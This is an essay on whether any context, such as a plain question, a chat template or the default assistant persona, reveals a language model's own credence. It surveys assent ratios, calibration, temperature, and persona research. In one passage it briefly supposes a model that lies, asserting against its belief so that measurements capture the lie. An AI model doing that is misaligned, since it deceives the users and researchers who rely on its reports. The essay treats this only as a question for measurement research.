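# Whether any neutral context reveals a language model's own credence

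## What a credence is and how context enters its measurement

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Researchers attribute credences to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to learn how far to trust an answer and whether a model reports its uncertainty honestly. To measure a credence, they must give the model some text and examine its output. The resulting number depends on that text, including parts that have no bearing on the proposition.

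In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked models how confident they were, as a percentage, that an answer to an exam question was correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and almost everything else stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave figures 11 percentage points higher, on average, when the answer appeared as its own reply. Across six models with public weights, the average gap was 18 points, ranging from under 2 for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B.

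The model's credence could be 60%, 71%, something in between, or none of these. Some context, such as a bare question, may show what the model itself believes, while other contexts distort it. Or the bare question may be just another context, and its answer may represent the model's own belief no better than the others do. "Context" here means all the text a model receives before it answers, including formatting that the user never sees. A context is privileged if there is a non-arbitrary reason to count its answers as the model's own credence.

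### What kind of thing a credence is

Economists and psychologists argued about the status of beliefs long before language models existed. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe the two main camps. Mentalists hold that beliefs and preferences are as real as electrons, even though nobody observes them directly. Behaviourists hold that they are constructs that redescribe what people do. If Franz walks to Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes Starbucks has some and his office has none, a mentalist would say that this belief is a state Franz is in and that it helps to cause the walk. A behaviourist would call the belief a convenient way to organise facts about Franz's choices, and would add that two theories that predict the same choices don't differ in any way that matters. Dietrich and List side with the mentalists. They argue partly that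 a theory can be about more than its evidence, just as archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived.

Betting is the simplest way to derive a numerical credence from an agent's choices. In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) describe a bet as fair for an agent who would willingly take either side of it, and the agent's credence as the price of a fair bet divided by the prize. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if it rains. Someone equally willing to buy or sell it for 73 cents has a credence of 0.73 in rain.

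*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that when researchers say a model is 75% sure, they generally mean it in the mentalist sense. Researchers support such statements with the model's reports and the frequency of its answers, whereas a behaviourist would point to consistent choices. They also expect credences to give insight into how the model processes a question. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences in this sense, but they call the evidence inconclusive and doubt that existing methods would track these credences if they exist.

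Context plays a different role in each of the two readings. If a credence is a real state, there may be a single one somewhere in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which each context measures well or badly. The state might instead form anew in each conversation, in which case two contexts might both correctly measure different things. If a credence is a pattern in choices, someone has to decide whether the pattern includes the choices the model makes in one context or those it makes in all of them.

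In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) take a practical position between the camps, treating a model's belief about a case as one hidden number between 0 and 1, which each response reflects with some noise. For each case, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, they collect responses to 16 prompts, including requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets with specified payoffs. Then they check whether a single number, inferred from some of the responses, predicts the rest. On this approach, a probability that the model states is an imperfect measurement of its belief, just as its other responses are.

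### How a model turns text into a number

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a reply, software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever document it receives. Post-training is the later training that turns it into an assistant. The default assistant is the character the finished model plays when nobody requests another role. A persona is any character a model can be led to speak as, including the default assistant.

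Even after post-training, the model receives one long sequence of tokens. A chat template converts a conversation into that sequence by inserting markers that show where each turn begins and whose turn it is. Application developers often add a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation, but some templates have no separate role for it. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) gave Qwen and Llama models its system instruction in a separate role, but had to put the same words at the start of the user's turn for Gemma, which has no such role.

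Keeling and Street sort the common ways of measuring a model's confidence into three groups and illustrate them with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

- Stated confidence is a probability that the model gives in words or figures. The researcher asks how confident the model is that Fincher directed the film, and records "75%" as a credence of 0.75. Because the reply is a random draw, a second run may give another figure.
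- Agreement among repeated answers avoids asking about confidence at all. The researcher asks who directed the film 100 times. If 95 replies name Fincher, the estimate is 0.95; if 40 name Fincher and the others name Quentin Tarantino or Sofia Coppola, it is 0.40.
- Token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of an answer. The researcher writes "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and reads off the probability of "True" as the next token, without needing the model to write anything.

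Researchers usually refine that last method, since a model can affirm a claim in several ways and may also put some probability on words that neither affirm nor deny it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a typical formula. It adds up the probabilities of "True", "true", "TRUE" and "Yes", does the same for the corresponding negative words, and divides the affirmative total by the sum of both to get an assent ratio.

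An invented example shows how context gets into the arithmetic. Before it outputs probabilities, a model computes a raw score for each token, and a standard formula converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" matter, and that after a plain question "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.0. The probability of "yes" is then

exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.0)) = 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73.

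Now put an irrelevant sentence about the weather in front of the question, and suppose the scores become 1.0 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no". The same formula gives

exp(1.0) / (exp(1.0) + exp(1.5)) = 2.72 / 7.20 = 0.38.

The weights and the claim are the same in both runs. The probability of "yes" depends only on the difference between the two scores, which the preface moved from +1.0 to −0.5. Counting repeated answers would show the same shift, with about 73 replies in 100 being "yes" without the preface and about 38 with it. Stated confidence might change differently, because "73%" is itself a string of tokens with scores of its own. Even without the preface, the question's wording, its question mark and the template's markers all helped to produce the scores of 2.0 and 1.0.

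A smaller shift would have left the most likely answer unchanged, so anyone who looked only at answers would have missed it. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) reports real cases of this. The experimenters asked factual questions, such as what the official language of Brazil is, after a text that supported a wrong answer. Some texts greatly changed the probability of the correct answer, but it remained the most likely one.

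Some shifts are appropriate, since a rational reader's credence should also change if the preface contains evidence about the claim. Other contexts change the model's task. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B got 99.0% of a set of factual questions right with an empty context and 11.8% after an "opposite day" prompt, but few people would infer that its beliefs about the facts had changed. Role-play is harder to classify. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) note that a model can say that the Earth orbits the Sun and then say the reverse when it plays Aristotle. They use truth probes, simple classifiers that tell true from false statements by a model's internal activity, to check whether anything changes internally as well as in what the model says. Personas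 can also affect stated confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues found that three models gave stereotyped confidence estimates when told to answer as an expert, a layman, or someone of a particular race, gender or age. Shifts are a problem for measurement when the added text is neither evidence nor an instruction.

### Three things "default" can mean

People use "default" for at least three conditions of a language model, and the model can give different numbers in each. This complicates the natural proposal to measure a model's credence in its default condition.

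One candidate for a neutral context is the emptiest input. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in belief as a departure from what the model says or does with an empty context. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls the answer without added context the model's "natural response". Its tests cover opinion questions from the World Values Survey as well as factual ones, so only part of the work concerns credence. In practice, "empty" tends to mean that the experimenter added nothing, though the software may have added text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) lists what its test models' templates inserted automatically. Llama-3 and Mistral-7B got no system prompt. Qwen2.5 got "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." The Ministral-3 models got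 a long system prompt with an unfilled slot for the date. The same question, typed alone, would therefore have reached these models in quite different contexts.

"Default" can also mean the prompt that evaluators customarily use. For MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, this might be a line announcing a multiple-choice question, then the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". Such a prompt is far from empty, and its main advantage is that researchers can compare new results with old ones. The customary prompt also varies with the purpose. *Confidently Deceptive* checks a model's earlier answer in a fresh context with no system prompt, role instruction or reasoning, but that context must still include the answer.

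The remaining sense is the condition that post-training aimed at, in which the default assistant replies to a user's message inside the chat template. Most people use models this way, but it may not suit an evaluator's methods. For one of the models in *Confidently Deceptive*, the template left no usable probability on "True" or "False" at the start of the reply, so the experimenters couldn't compute that score.

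Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave MMLU questions to each model in three arrangements: the base model, the post-trained model without its chat template, and the post-trained model with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points in the base model, 12 in the post-trained model without the template, and 17 with it. Accuracy barely differed between the last two arrangements (68.8% and 69.1%), so mostly the confidence changed. The experimenters also worded the instruction slightly differently when they used the template, so the template's markers may not account for the whole difference. But a researcher who wanted to measure this model's "default" confidence could defend any of the three arrangements, and would get different numbers depending on which they chose.

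### What might make a context privileged

Several considerations could favour one context over the rest, and people who disagree about neutral contexts often weigh them differently.

- There might be a reason for the choice that isn't arbitrary. Keeling and Street offer a model of such a reason in their discussion of temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's output probabilities: the value 1 has a special claim because developers typically use it in training. They see no equivalent for wording. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same and can yield different probabilities, so a rule that relies on either one favours it arbitrarily.
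- The number might be stable under small changes. If a sentence about the weather takes it from 0.73 to 0.38, it is hard to see what the 0.73 measured. Stability can depend on the subject, however. In the Gemma tests, a conversation about chakras left accuracy on general factual questions at 95.0%, but accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero. A number can also be stable for the wrong reason, as when a model stays firmly in character.
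- It might be independent of the asker. A credence in a chemical fact shouldn't depend on whether the question comes from a chemist or a child, or on what the questioner hopes to hear. An unmarked prompt, one that puts a question without saying who is asking or who should answer, looks like a way to secure this. It works only if the model doesn't fill in an asker of its own.
- It might be accurate. Researchers call probabilities calibrated when, for instance, 80% of the claims that receive 80% turn out to be true. On this test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend showing a model its answer as if the user had supplied it, because calibration improved. Even so, the confidence that models assigned to four mutually exclusive options added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on the method, where it should have been 100%. (With the answers in the model's own turn, the totals were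 198% to 315%.) Keeling and Street also relay a worry from earlier researchers that a model could achieve calibration just by imitating a calibrated person.
- It might explain behaviour. A model that puts an event at 60% and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds gives some reason to doubt the 60%. A behaviourist will want a credence to fit the model's choices because that is what a credence is; a mentalist will want the same thing as evidence that the number picks out a state which does some causal work. Either way the test needs choices to compare with the number, and the model makes those in some context too.

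## Defining credence by the answer to a plain question

The most direct way to settle which context counts is to define a model's credence by its answer to one form of question. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Is it the case that p?", where p is any proposition.

This definition has several advantages. The question supplies no evidence, assigns no role and gives no instruction, so a "no" can't result from an order to reverse every answer, as it did for the Gemma model on "opposite day". The same question works for every proposition, which stops an experimenter from adjusting the prompt for each claim until the numbers look right. The definition also relies on a connection people already use with each other, since someone who believes a claim tends to agree when asked about it. Finally, it settles which probability counts as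 the credence when two prompts give different ones. If a sentence about the weather moves the probability of "yes" from 0.73 to 0.38, a defender of the plain question can say that the credence was 0.73 and that the sentence disturbed the measurement.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues arrive at their proposal, the Minimal Assent Connection, by correcting two simpler definitions. Suppose that after "Is it the case that p?" a model assigns a probability of 0.38 to "yes", 0.12 to other ways of agreeing, 0.19 to "no", 0.01 to other ways of disagreeing, and 0.30 to replies that do neither.

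The simplest definition equates the credence with the probability of "yes", here 0.38. That is too low, because a model can also agree by replying "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". So the next definition adds up the probabilities of all such replies:

as(p) = sum of P(s | "Is it the case that p?") over every reply s that affirms p.

This gives 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50, which is still too low. A model may reply that, as an AI, it can't address questions of this kind, and such a reply has nothing to do with how strongly it believes p. Yet every bit of probability that goes to evasions lowers as(p). Hofweber and colleagues therefore compute a matching sum for dissent, ds(p), which is 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.20 in the example, and compare the two:

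cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)) = 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.714.

This is the assent ratio. Nobody can list every way of agreeing, so they suggest using only "yes" and "no" in practice. In the example, that gives 0.38 / 0.57 = 0.667, though the accuracy of the approximation will vary between models. A longer list can't contain both "yes" and "yes, indeed", since the probability of a reply that starts with "yes" already includes the probability of the longer one.

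Hofweber and colleagues prefer to leave the model and the input unchanged, although it would be easier to tell the model to answer yes or no, or to block all other tokens and rescale what remains. An added instruction changes the text that the model continues, and blocking tokens changes the model, so in either case the method would no longer apply to any model as it stands. The choice matters for neutral contexts because the instruction "Answer yes or no" would remove evasions but might also change how "yes" compares with "no", and no later arithmetic could undo that. The ratio removes evasions after the model has produced its probabilities, so removing them cannot affect that comparison.

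The paper acknowledges that its definition covers only what it calls revealed belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers. If a model could lie, that is, assert something contrary to what it believes, the assent ratio would measure the lie. Describing such a case would require some way of knowing what the model believes apart from the text it produces, and the paper leaves open whether this is possible.

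They also doubt that base models have beliefs. The ratio can be computed for a base model, but training rewards the model for matching text, whether or not the text is true. An internal state that represents something false may therefore be working as it should, whereas on their view a false belief is defective simply because it is false. They think that post-training which rewards truthfulness can supply the missing aim of truth, so they apply the norms of rational belief to some assistants but not, in general, to the base models they are built from.

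### What to do with "probably"

Keeling and Street examine the same formula under the name "normalised bridge principle" and reject it. They reach it by the same route, starting from "yes", adding its synonyms and then dividing by assent plus dissent. Their first objection is that the division discards relevant replies. When the question is whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, discarding "triangle" loses nothing, but "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" express attitudes to the claim just as "yes" and "no" do. If "yes" counts because of what it means, it is hard to see why "probably" shouldn't.

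A model should reply "I am certain that p" only if its credence in p is very high. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out when calculating the credence so that they can check whether the model meets that standard. Including them would make the check partly circular. They suggest splitting "I am quite sure that p" into the claim p, which counts as assent, and a separate comment on the model's own confidence.

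This works better for "I am quite sure" than for weaker hedges. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.04 to "yes", 0.01 to "no" and 0.95 to "probably not". Its assent ratio is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80, so the definition would give it 80% confidence in a claim to which it nearly always answers "probably not". Including the hedges is also difficult. Keeling and Street point out that a 12% probability of "probably" involves two scales, the probability of the word and the degree of confidence the word expresses, and they see no obvious way to combine it with a 70% probability of "yes". The ratio seems trustworthy when a model rarely hedges, but not when it hedges most of the time.

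### Credences that sum to more than one

Suppose the first model, whose assent ratio for p is 0.714, is also asked "Is it the case that not-p?" and assigns probability 0.35 to assent, 0.25 to dissent and 0.40 to other replies. Its credence in not-p is then 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.583. Its credences in p and not-p sum to about 1.30, although exactly one of the two propositions is true.

Hofweber and colleagues think this may be a fault in the model rather than proof that the formula doesn't measure credence. People have incoherent credences too, and a definition of credence shouldn't make incoherence impossible. They discuss the equation as(not-p) = ds(p), which would require the model to affirm the negation exactly as readily as it denies the original claim. (In the example these are 0.35 and 0.20.) They call this at best a norm of rationality and keep it out of the definition. The equation is also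 stricter than coherence requires. The two credences sum to 1 whenever the odds of assent to dissent on not-p are the reverse of the odds on p, so a model could evade the negated question far more often than the original one and still be coherent.

To justify the norm, they borrow an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. The score for a set of credences is the sum of their squared distances from the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. Credences of 0.714 in p and 0.583 in its negation score 0.42 if p is true and 0.68 if it is false. Credences of 0.57 and 0.43, which sum to 1, score 0.37 and 0.65. The second pair does better whether p is true or false, and Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better in every case. Anything that aims at accurate credences therefore has a reason to avoid incoherent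 ones.

According to Hofweber and colleagues, a base model has no such aim and learned from text that contradicts itself, so a sum of 1.30 would not be a fault in it. Even an assistant's incoherence is therefore hard to diagnose, since it might be a lapse of rationality or a faithful copy of incoherent text from the first stage of training. Hofweber and colleagues propose to separate the two by training new models on partly synthetic text of known coherence. In early results, the models' probabilities appeared to be more incoherent when the training text was more incoherent.

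Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran a close variant of the negation test on Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights. Each of their 160 items was a text with exactly one correct label out of three, for instance whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For every label X they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", and computed the ratio from "yes" and "no". People disagree about how to classify some of these texts, so the numbers are not credences in settled facts. The experimenters also put a system prompt and definitions before the question, which the Minimal Assent Connection would not allow.

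The sum of the two ratios differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. Most sums were below 1, unlike the one in the invented example, and the average sum was about 0.74. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model leaned towards "no" on both questions. The questions don't seem to make errors this large unavoidable, since Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained to return probabilities instead of text, was off by only 0.064 on the same pairs.

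So far this fits a fault in the model, but Li and colleagues also had Qwen state its probabilities as numbers. The average miss fell to 0.122, and the sums now tended to be slightly above 1. They conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the method of extracting a probability, not only from the model's underlying judgement. If Qwen had one set of incoherent credences, we would expect both methods to show roughly the same incoherence. We therefore can't tell from a failed negation test alone whether the fault lies in the model or in the definition.

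### Whether irrationality explains away the wording

Even if Hofweber and colleagues are right about negation, their reply doesn't answer Keeling and Street's second objection, that any such rule arbitrarily favours one of several equivalent wordings. The negation test compares credences in two propositions, but the wording objection arises even for a single proposition.

Suppose "Is it the case that p?" gives a ratio of 0.71 and "Is it true that p?" gives 0.60. If the definition names the first wording, 0.60 isn't a credence. The model has broken no coherence norm, because those norms govern how credences relate to one another and it has only one credence in p. If the definition allows both wordings, the model has two credences in p, and the definition has failed to pick out a single number. In either case, calling the model irrational gives no reason to prefer 0.71 to 0.60. Different plain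 wordings do produce different ratios, and the size of the difference is an empirical question.

Fixing the frame of the question doesn't remove the choice either. The p in the formula is a proposition, but a prompt contains a sentence. "Is it the case that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and "Is it the case that the director of *Fight Club* was Fincher?" use the same frame, as would a version with Fincher's first name. Negation adds more options. Li and colleagues avoided "Is the label not X?" because English speakers can hear a negative question as a leading one. So even if everyone agreed on "Is it the case that", each proposition would have many canonical questions, and the assent ratio would assign a number to each sentence rather than to the proposition.

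A defender has two decent answers. One is to treat the wording as a convention, like the sea level from which surveyors measure heights. An agreed question would improve on every research group writing its own, because it would make results comparable. But it wouldn't establish the claim at issue, that one context shows what the model itself believes, just as surveyors' use of sea level doesn't make heights measured from it the true ones.

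The other answer is that the same problem arises with people. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026), an audience member objects to talk of a language model's beliefs, and the speaker replies that people's beliefs are not clearly consistent either, and that the beliefs researchers elicit from people depend on the method they use. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from the effects of wording that models have no credences, but it doesn't help us choose a wording. Psychologists who find that two questionnaires give different results don't usually conclude that one revealed the belief and the other distorted it.

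### Temperature and sampling

Keeling and Street think that two other choices can escape the charge of arbitrariness, and their argument is the best available model for what a defence of a canonical question would need. The first choice is the temperature, T, by which the software divides every token's score before it converts scores to probabilities:

probability of token k = exp(score of k / T) / sum of exp(score of i / T) over all tokens i.

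If we consider only "yes" and "no", and "yes" scores 1 point higher, the probability of "yes" is 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.73 at 1 and 0.62 at 2. The probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero, and 0.5 as the temperature becomes very high. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights. Keeling and Street reason that if the model has a credence, it is presumably encoded in those weights, so a setting that the user chooses shouldn't be able to alter it. Unless there is a reason to treat one temperature as the correct one, then, the probabilities are a poor guide to credence.

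There is a reason to prefer the temperature that developers used in training, typically 1. During training, software computes the model's probabilities at that temperature, compares them with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If the developers had trained at a temperature of 2, the model's scores for the tokens would have had to be twice as far apart to produce the same probabilities. A 1-point gap between two scores therefore can't be converted into relative probabilities without a temperature, and the training temperature is the one the scores were fitted to.

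The second choice is how to draw tokens from the probabilities, which matters when estimating credence from repeated answers. Many applications use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p (unrelated to the proposition p). With "yes" at 0.73 and "no" at 0.27, a threshold of 0.7 leaves "yes" as the only option. A researcher who asked the question a hundred times would get "yes" every time and record a credence of 1. Top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable tokens, has the same effect when k is 1. Keeling and Street recommend a top-p threshold of 1, which excludes no tokens and so preserves the probabilities the model learned.

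### Doubts that remain at the preferred settings

These settings remove two sources of distortion, but Keeling and Street don't think this shows that what remains is a credence. They know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies of a model's answers follow its degrees of belief. If 100 stated figures clustered between 93% and 97%, they would find it plausible to infer a credence near 95%, but that inference also requires such a mechanism. Token confidence has the further problem that it measures the probability of words, while credences are about propositions. The three methods also share weaknesses, because the input and temperature determine the output probabilities, which together with the sampling method determine the frequencies. Keeling and Street leave open that some method might work, but hold that even if models have credences, the figures in the research literature may be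 generally false.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, give a reason to expect a mismatch between credence and assent ratio. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone is rewarded for each correct prediction, their best policy is to predict heads every time, which is right in 60% of cases. Predicting heads only 60% of the time would be right in 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that post-training has rewarded for correct answers should likewise put nearly all its probability on the answer it considers more likely, so it could have a credence of 0.60 in p and an assent ratio close to 1. Wagner and Abend regard treating such probabilities as confidence as a category error, and they think the overconfidence that researchers keep finding in them is to be expected.

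Post-training doesn't usually push probabilities all the way to 0 or 1, because developers add a penalty for moving far from the original model's probabilities. But the penalty weakens the case for a temperature of 1 in another way. Suppose a model starts out evenly split between "yes" and "no", and training rewards only correct answers, on questions where "yes" is right 60% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal probability of "yes" is 0.88. With a weight of 0.05, it is 0.98. Developers choose that weight, and it sharpens or flattens the probabilities just as temperature does. So although 1 is the right temperature for reading a post-trained model's probabilities, how extreme they are may still depend on a setting unrelated to p.

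Wagner and Abend would instead ask a plain question about the probability itself. Training that rewards accuracy then doesn't encourage exaggeration, since the accurate reply to "How likely is heads?" is 60%. They grant that current models often state badly calibrated probabilities, but think better training could fix this. Smolin and Wilder provide some support. They inferred a model's belief from many of its responses, asked it once for a probability directly, and compared how well each predicted the model's behavior elsewhere. For the best models, the single reply achieved over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but for weak models it did much worse.

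Hofweber and colleagues could object that this is no longer about credence. They distinguish a credence of 99% that Paris is in France from the belief that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France. The first is a strong belief about Paris, and the second is a belief about a probability, which can be held strongly or weakly. On this view a stated probability is at best a report of a credence, and the report could be mistaken. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't solve the assent ratio's problem with the coin. The choice of plain question therefore depends partly on what one takes a credence to be, and a request for a probability can be worded in as many ways as "Is it the case that p?".

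### Whether training singles out a prompt

Keeling and Street defend a temperature of 1 by pointing out that training used it. The same defense doesn't work for a prompt, because training used an enormous number of contexts. Every position in every document gives the model a new context and a token to predict, and the software corrects all these predictions at the same temperature. This makes 1 special among temperatures, but no question has a comparable role in training.

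Frequency is a poor basis for choosing the question's wording. "Is it the case that" sounds like a philosophy seminar or a cross-examination, and people more often just ask "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", so choosing the most common wording would probably mean changing the question in the Minimal Assent Connection. A common wording also isn't necessarily neutral. In the training text, what follows a question depends on who tends to ask it in those words and what sort of answer they tend to get, and a well-trained model learns those associations along with the facts. A temperature of 1 preserves them. The model can therefore give different probabilities for "Is it the case that p?" and "Is it true that p?", and setting the temperature to 1 gives no reason to prefer either set.

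The chat template is a more promising candidate, because developers place the same markers around almost every conversation in post-training. Taken literally, the formula of Hofweber and colleagues omits those markers and conditions on the question alone. That input is natural for a base model, but they doubt that base models have beliefs. They are readier to attribute beliefs to assistants, which learned to answer inside a template. Removing the template can matter, as the fall in Llama 3.1 8B's overconfidence from 17 points to 12 suggests. Someone who took the training argument seriously would therefore put the template back, but would still have to decide which words to place inside it.

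## Treating the trained assistant as the holder of the credence

Post-training teaches a model both to use a chat template and to reply within it as one particular character. The case for keeping the template therefore leads to a stronger proposal, that the privileged context is the one post-training prepared the model for, and that the default assistant's credence is the model's own. On this view, if the same model affirms something else when playing Aristotle or when told to reverse its answers, those answers are evidence about the role or the instruction, not about the model's credence.

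This proposal avoids one difficulty of the Minimal Assent Connection because it picks out a speaker instead of a sentence. "Is it the case that p?" and "Is it true that p?" can both be fair questions to ask the same assistant. If they yield 0.71 and 0.60, a defender can treat the difference as measurement error.

The proposal also explains why a question with no surrounding text might be a poor test. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued with the metadata of a Jupyter notebook (a file format for programmers), as if the request had been a line in such a file, so the output doesn't express the assistant's opinion.

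### Truth as a standard that training supplies

One argument for the proposal draws on Hofweber and colleagues' reasons for doubting that base models have beliefs. They first point out that something can carry information without knowing it, as a dictionary does, or as snow does when animal tracks in it show us what wildlife lives nearby. So although models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something involves believing it, the information they carry isn't enough to show that they have beliefs.

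A belief also needs truth as its standard of correctness. Someone who has never cooked makes a mistake if they believe they are the head chef of a French restaurant, even if the belief gives them confidence in the kitchen, but they make no mistake if they only imagine it. A base model's internal states lack that standard even if they amount to a picture of the world, because their function is to predict text, and a false but simpler picture that predicted it better would fulfil that function. Post-training can change this if human raters reward truthful answers. The model's internal states then survive training partly because they help to produce true answers, so truth becomes part of their function.

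The conclusion so far is about which models have beliefs, and it doesn't establish that any context is privileged. The natural next step is to say that beliefs show best in the assistant's replies, because training rewarded the model for expressing them there and not for accuracy in a villain's dialogue. I think this is plausible, but it doesn't show that the beliefs belong to the assistant. The state that represents who directed *Fight Club* may be the same whichever character is speaking, and if truth is the standard for that state, it is presumably the standard in every context.

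Hofweber and colleagues also worry that the reward may be too loosely connected to truth, since raters can only reward what they believe to be true, though they add that similar worries arise about human perception. Raters also reward helpfulness, concision and elegance, and the argument gives no way to subtract the effect of these from an answer. The argument also doesn't always support treating an assistant as the holder of the credence. On their account, a model whose developers chose its first training text for truthfulness could have beliefs without post-training, and so without a default assistant to hold them.

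### Judging a disposition under normal conditions

A white shirt looks red under a red lamp, but we still call it white because we judge colours by how things look in normal light, such as daylight. The same reasoning might apply to beliefs. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, writes that to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. If a credence is a disposition, we should look for it under normal conditions, and for a post-trained model those would be the conditions that post-training prepared it for.

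Philosophers have good reasons to build normal conditions into dispositions. The simplest analysis equates a glass's disposition to break when struck with the fact that it would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes several ways in which this goes wrong, and each has a fairly close counterpart in a language model:

- Packing material can stop a fragile glass from breaking. An "opposite day" instruction similarly stops a model from affirming what it believes.
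- A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck near someone who hates the sound of styrofoam and tears up any dish that makes it. A model that plays Aristotle may likewise affirm a claim in which it has little credence.
- A dead wire can have a device attached that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it, so the test changes the property it was meant to detect. A question that includes persuasive evidence can do this to a credence.

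In each case the defender can say that the answer came from abnormal conditions, but some philosophers would describe the cases differently. Choi and Gundersen deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is instead disposed to break when struck without the packing. A model would then have one disposition for each context, all equally real, and "its credence" would be short for the disposition that interests us. But David Lewis held that dispositions depend only on an object's intrinsic properties, which suggests that the packed glass is fragile, since an unpacked duplicate clearly is. A model's weights are the same in every context, so Lewis's thesis fits the idea of a constant underlying credence, though it doesn't tell us which context reveals it.

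The colour analogy has a well-known weakness. In *Physicalism and objective colour*, Levine (1998) reports C. L. Hardin's objection that "normal conditions" and "normal human observer" have no principled analysis. Colour changes with the observer and the light, and Hardin concludes that objects have no colours of their own.

The defender of the assistant has a stronger case than someone who treats daylight as the standard for looking at shirts, because developers did prepare the model for a particular kind of conversation, while nobody designed daylight for that purpose. But they prepared it for helpful conversation, which may not be the best condition for reading a credence. A thermometer's manual specifies an operating range because the maker has checked that readings in that range are accurate. The chat template has no such assurance, since Llama 3.1 8B was more overconfident with it than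 without it.

### Where the default assistant lies among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default assistant inside three models with public weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They drew up 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and hive, with five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 responses per role. To capture the default, they asked the same questions under four system prompts that told the model to behave normally (for example, "Respond as yourself") and once with no system prompt, for another 1,200 responses.

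As a model writes a response, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues used another model to discard responses that didn't take on the role, then averaged the middle layer's activations over the rest. This gave each role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some roles got two positions, one for full performances and one for responses in which the model still called itself an AI. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the positions varied most.

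The main direction has bards, ghosts and leviathans towards one end and reviewers, evaluators and consultants towards the other, and it looks much the same in all three models. The experimenters found this direction without using the default responses, yet the average of those responses is only 0.03 from the nearer end, on a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the other nine directions they checked, the average is between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, so the default is unusual mainly on the main direction.

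The Assistant Axis itself comes from a subtraction:

axis = average activations of default responses − average activations of fully played roles.

A response's position is its projection onto this axis. In an invented two-dimensional example, the default average is (3, 1) and the role average is (1, 2). The axis is then (2, −1), with length √5, or about 2.24. The default scores (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 2.24 = 2.2, and the average role scores (1 × 2 − 2 × 1) / 2.24 = 0. A response at (2, 1.5) scores 1.1, halfway between them.

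Moving a model along the axis also changes its answers. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it replied that it was born in São Paulo.

The defender can cite this as evidence that the default assistant is a distinct condition that researchers can detect without trusting the model's description of itself. But it also gives some reason to doubt that the default is neutral, because the default lies at the edge of the roles, near the consultants, and we might expect a speaker with no particular character to lie somewhere in the middle. The study didn't measure credences, and it pooled responses with and without a system prompt, so it can't show whether the default's position differs between them.

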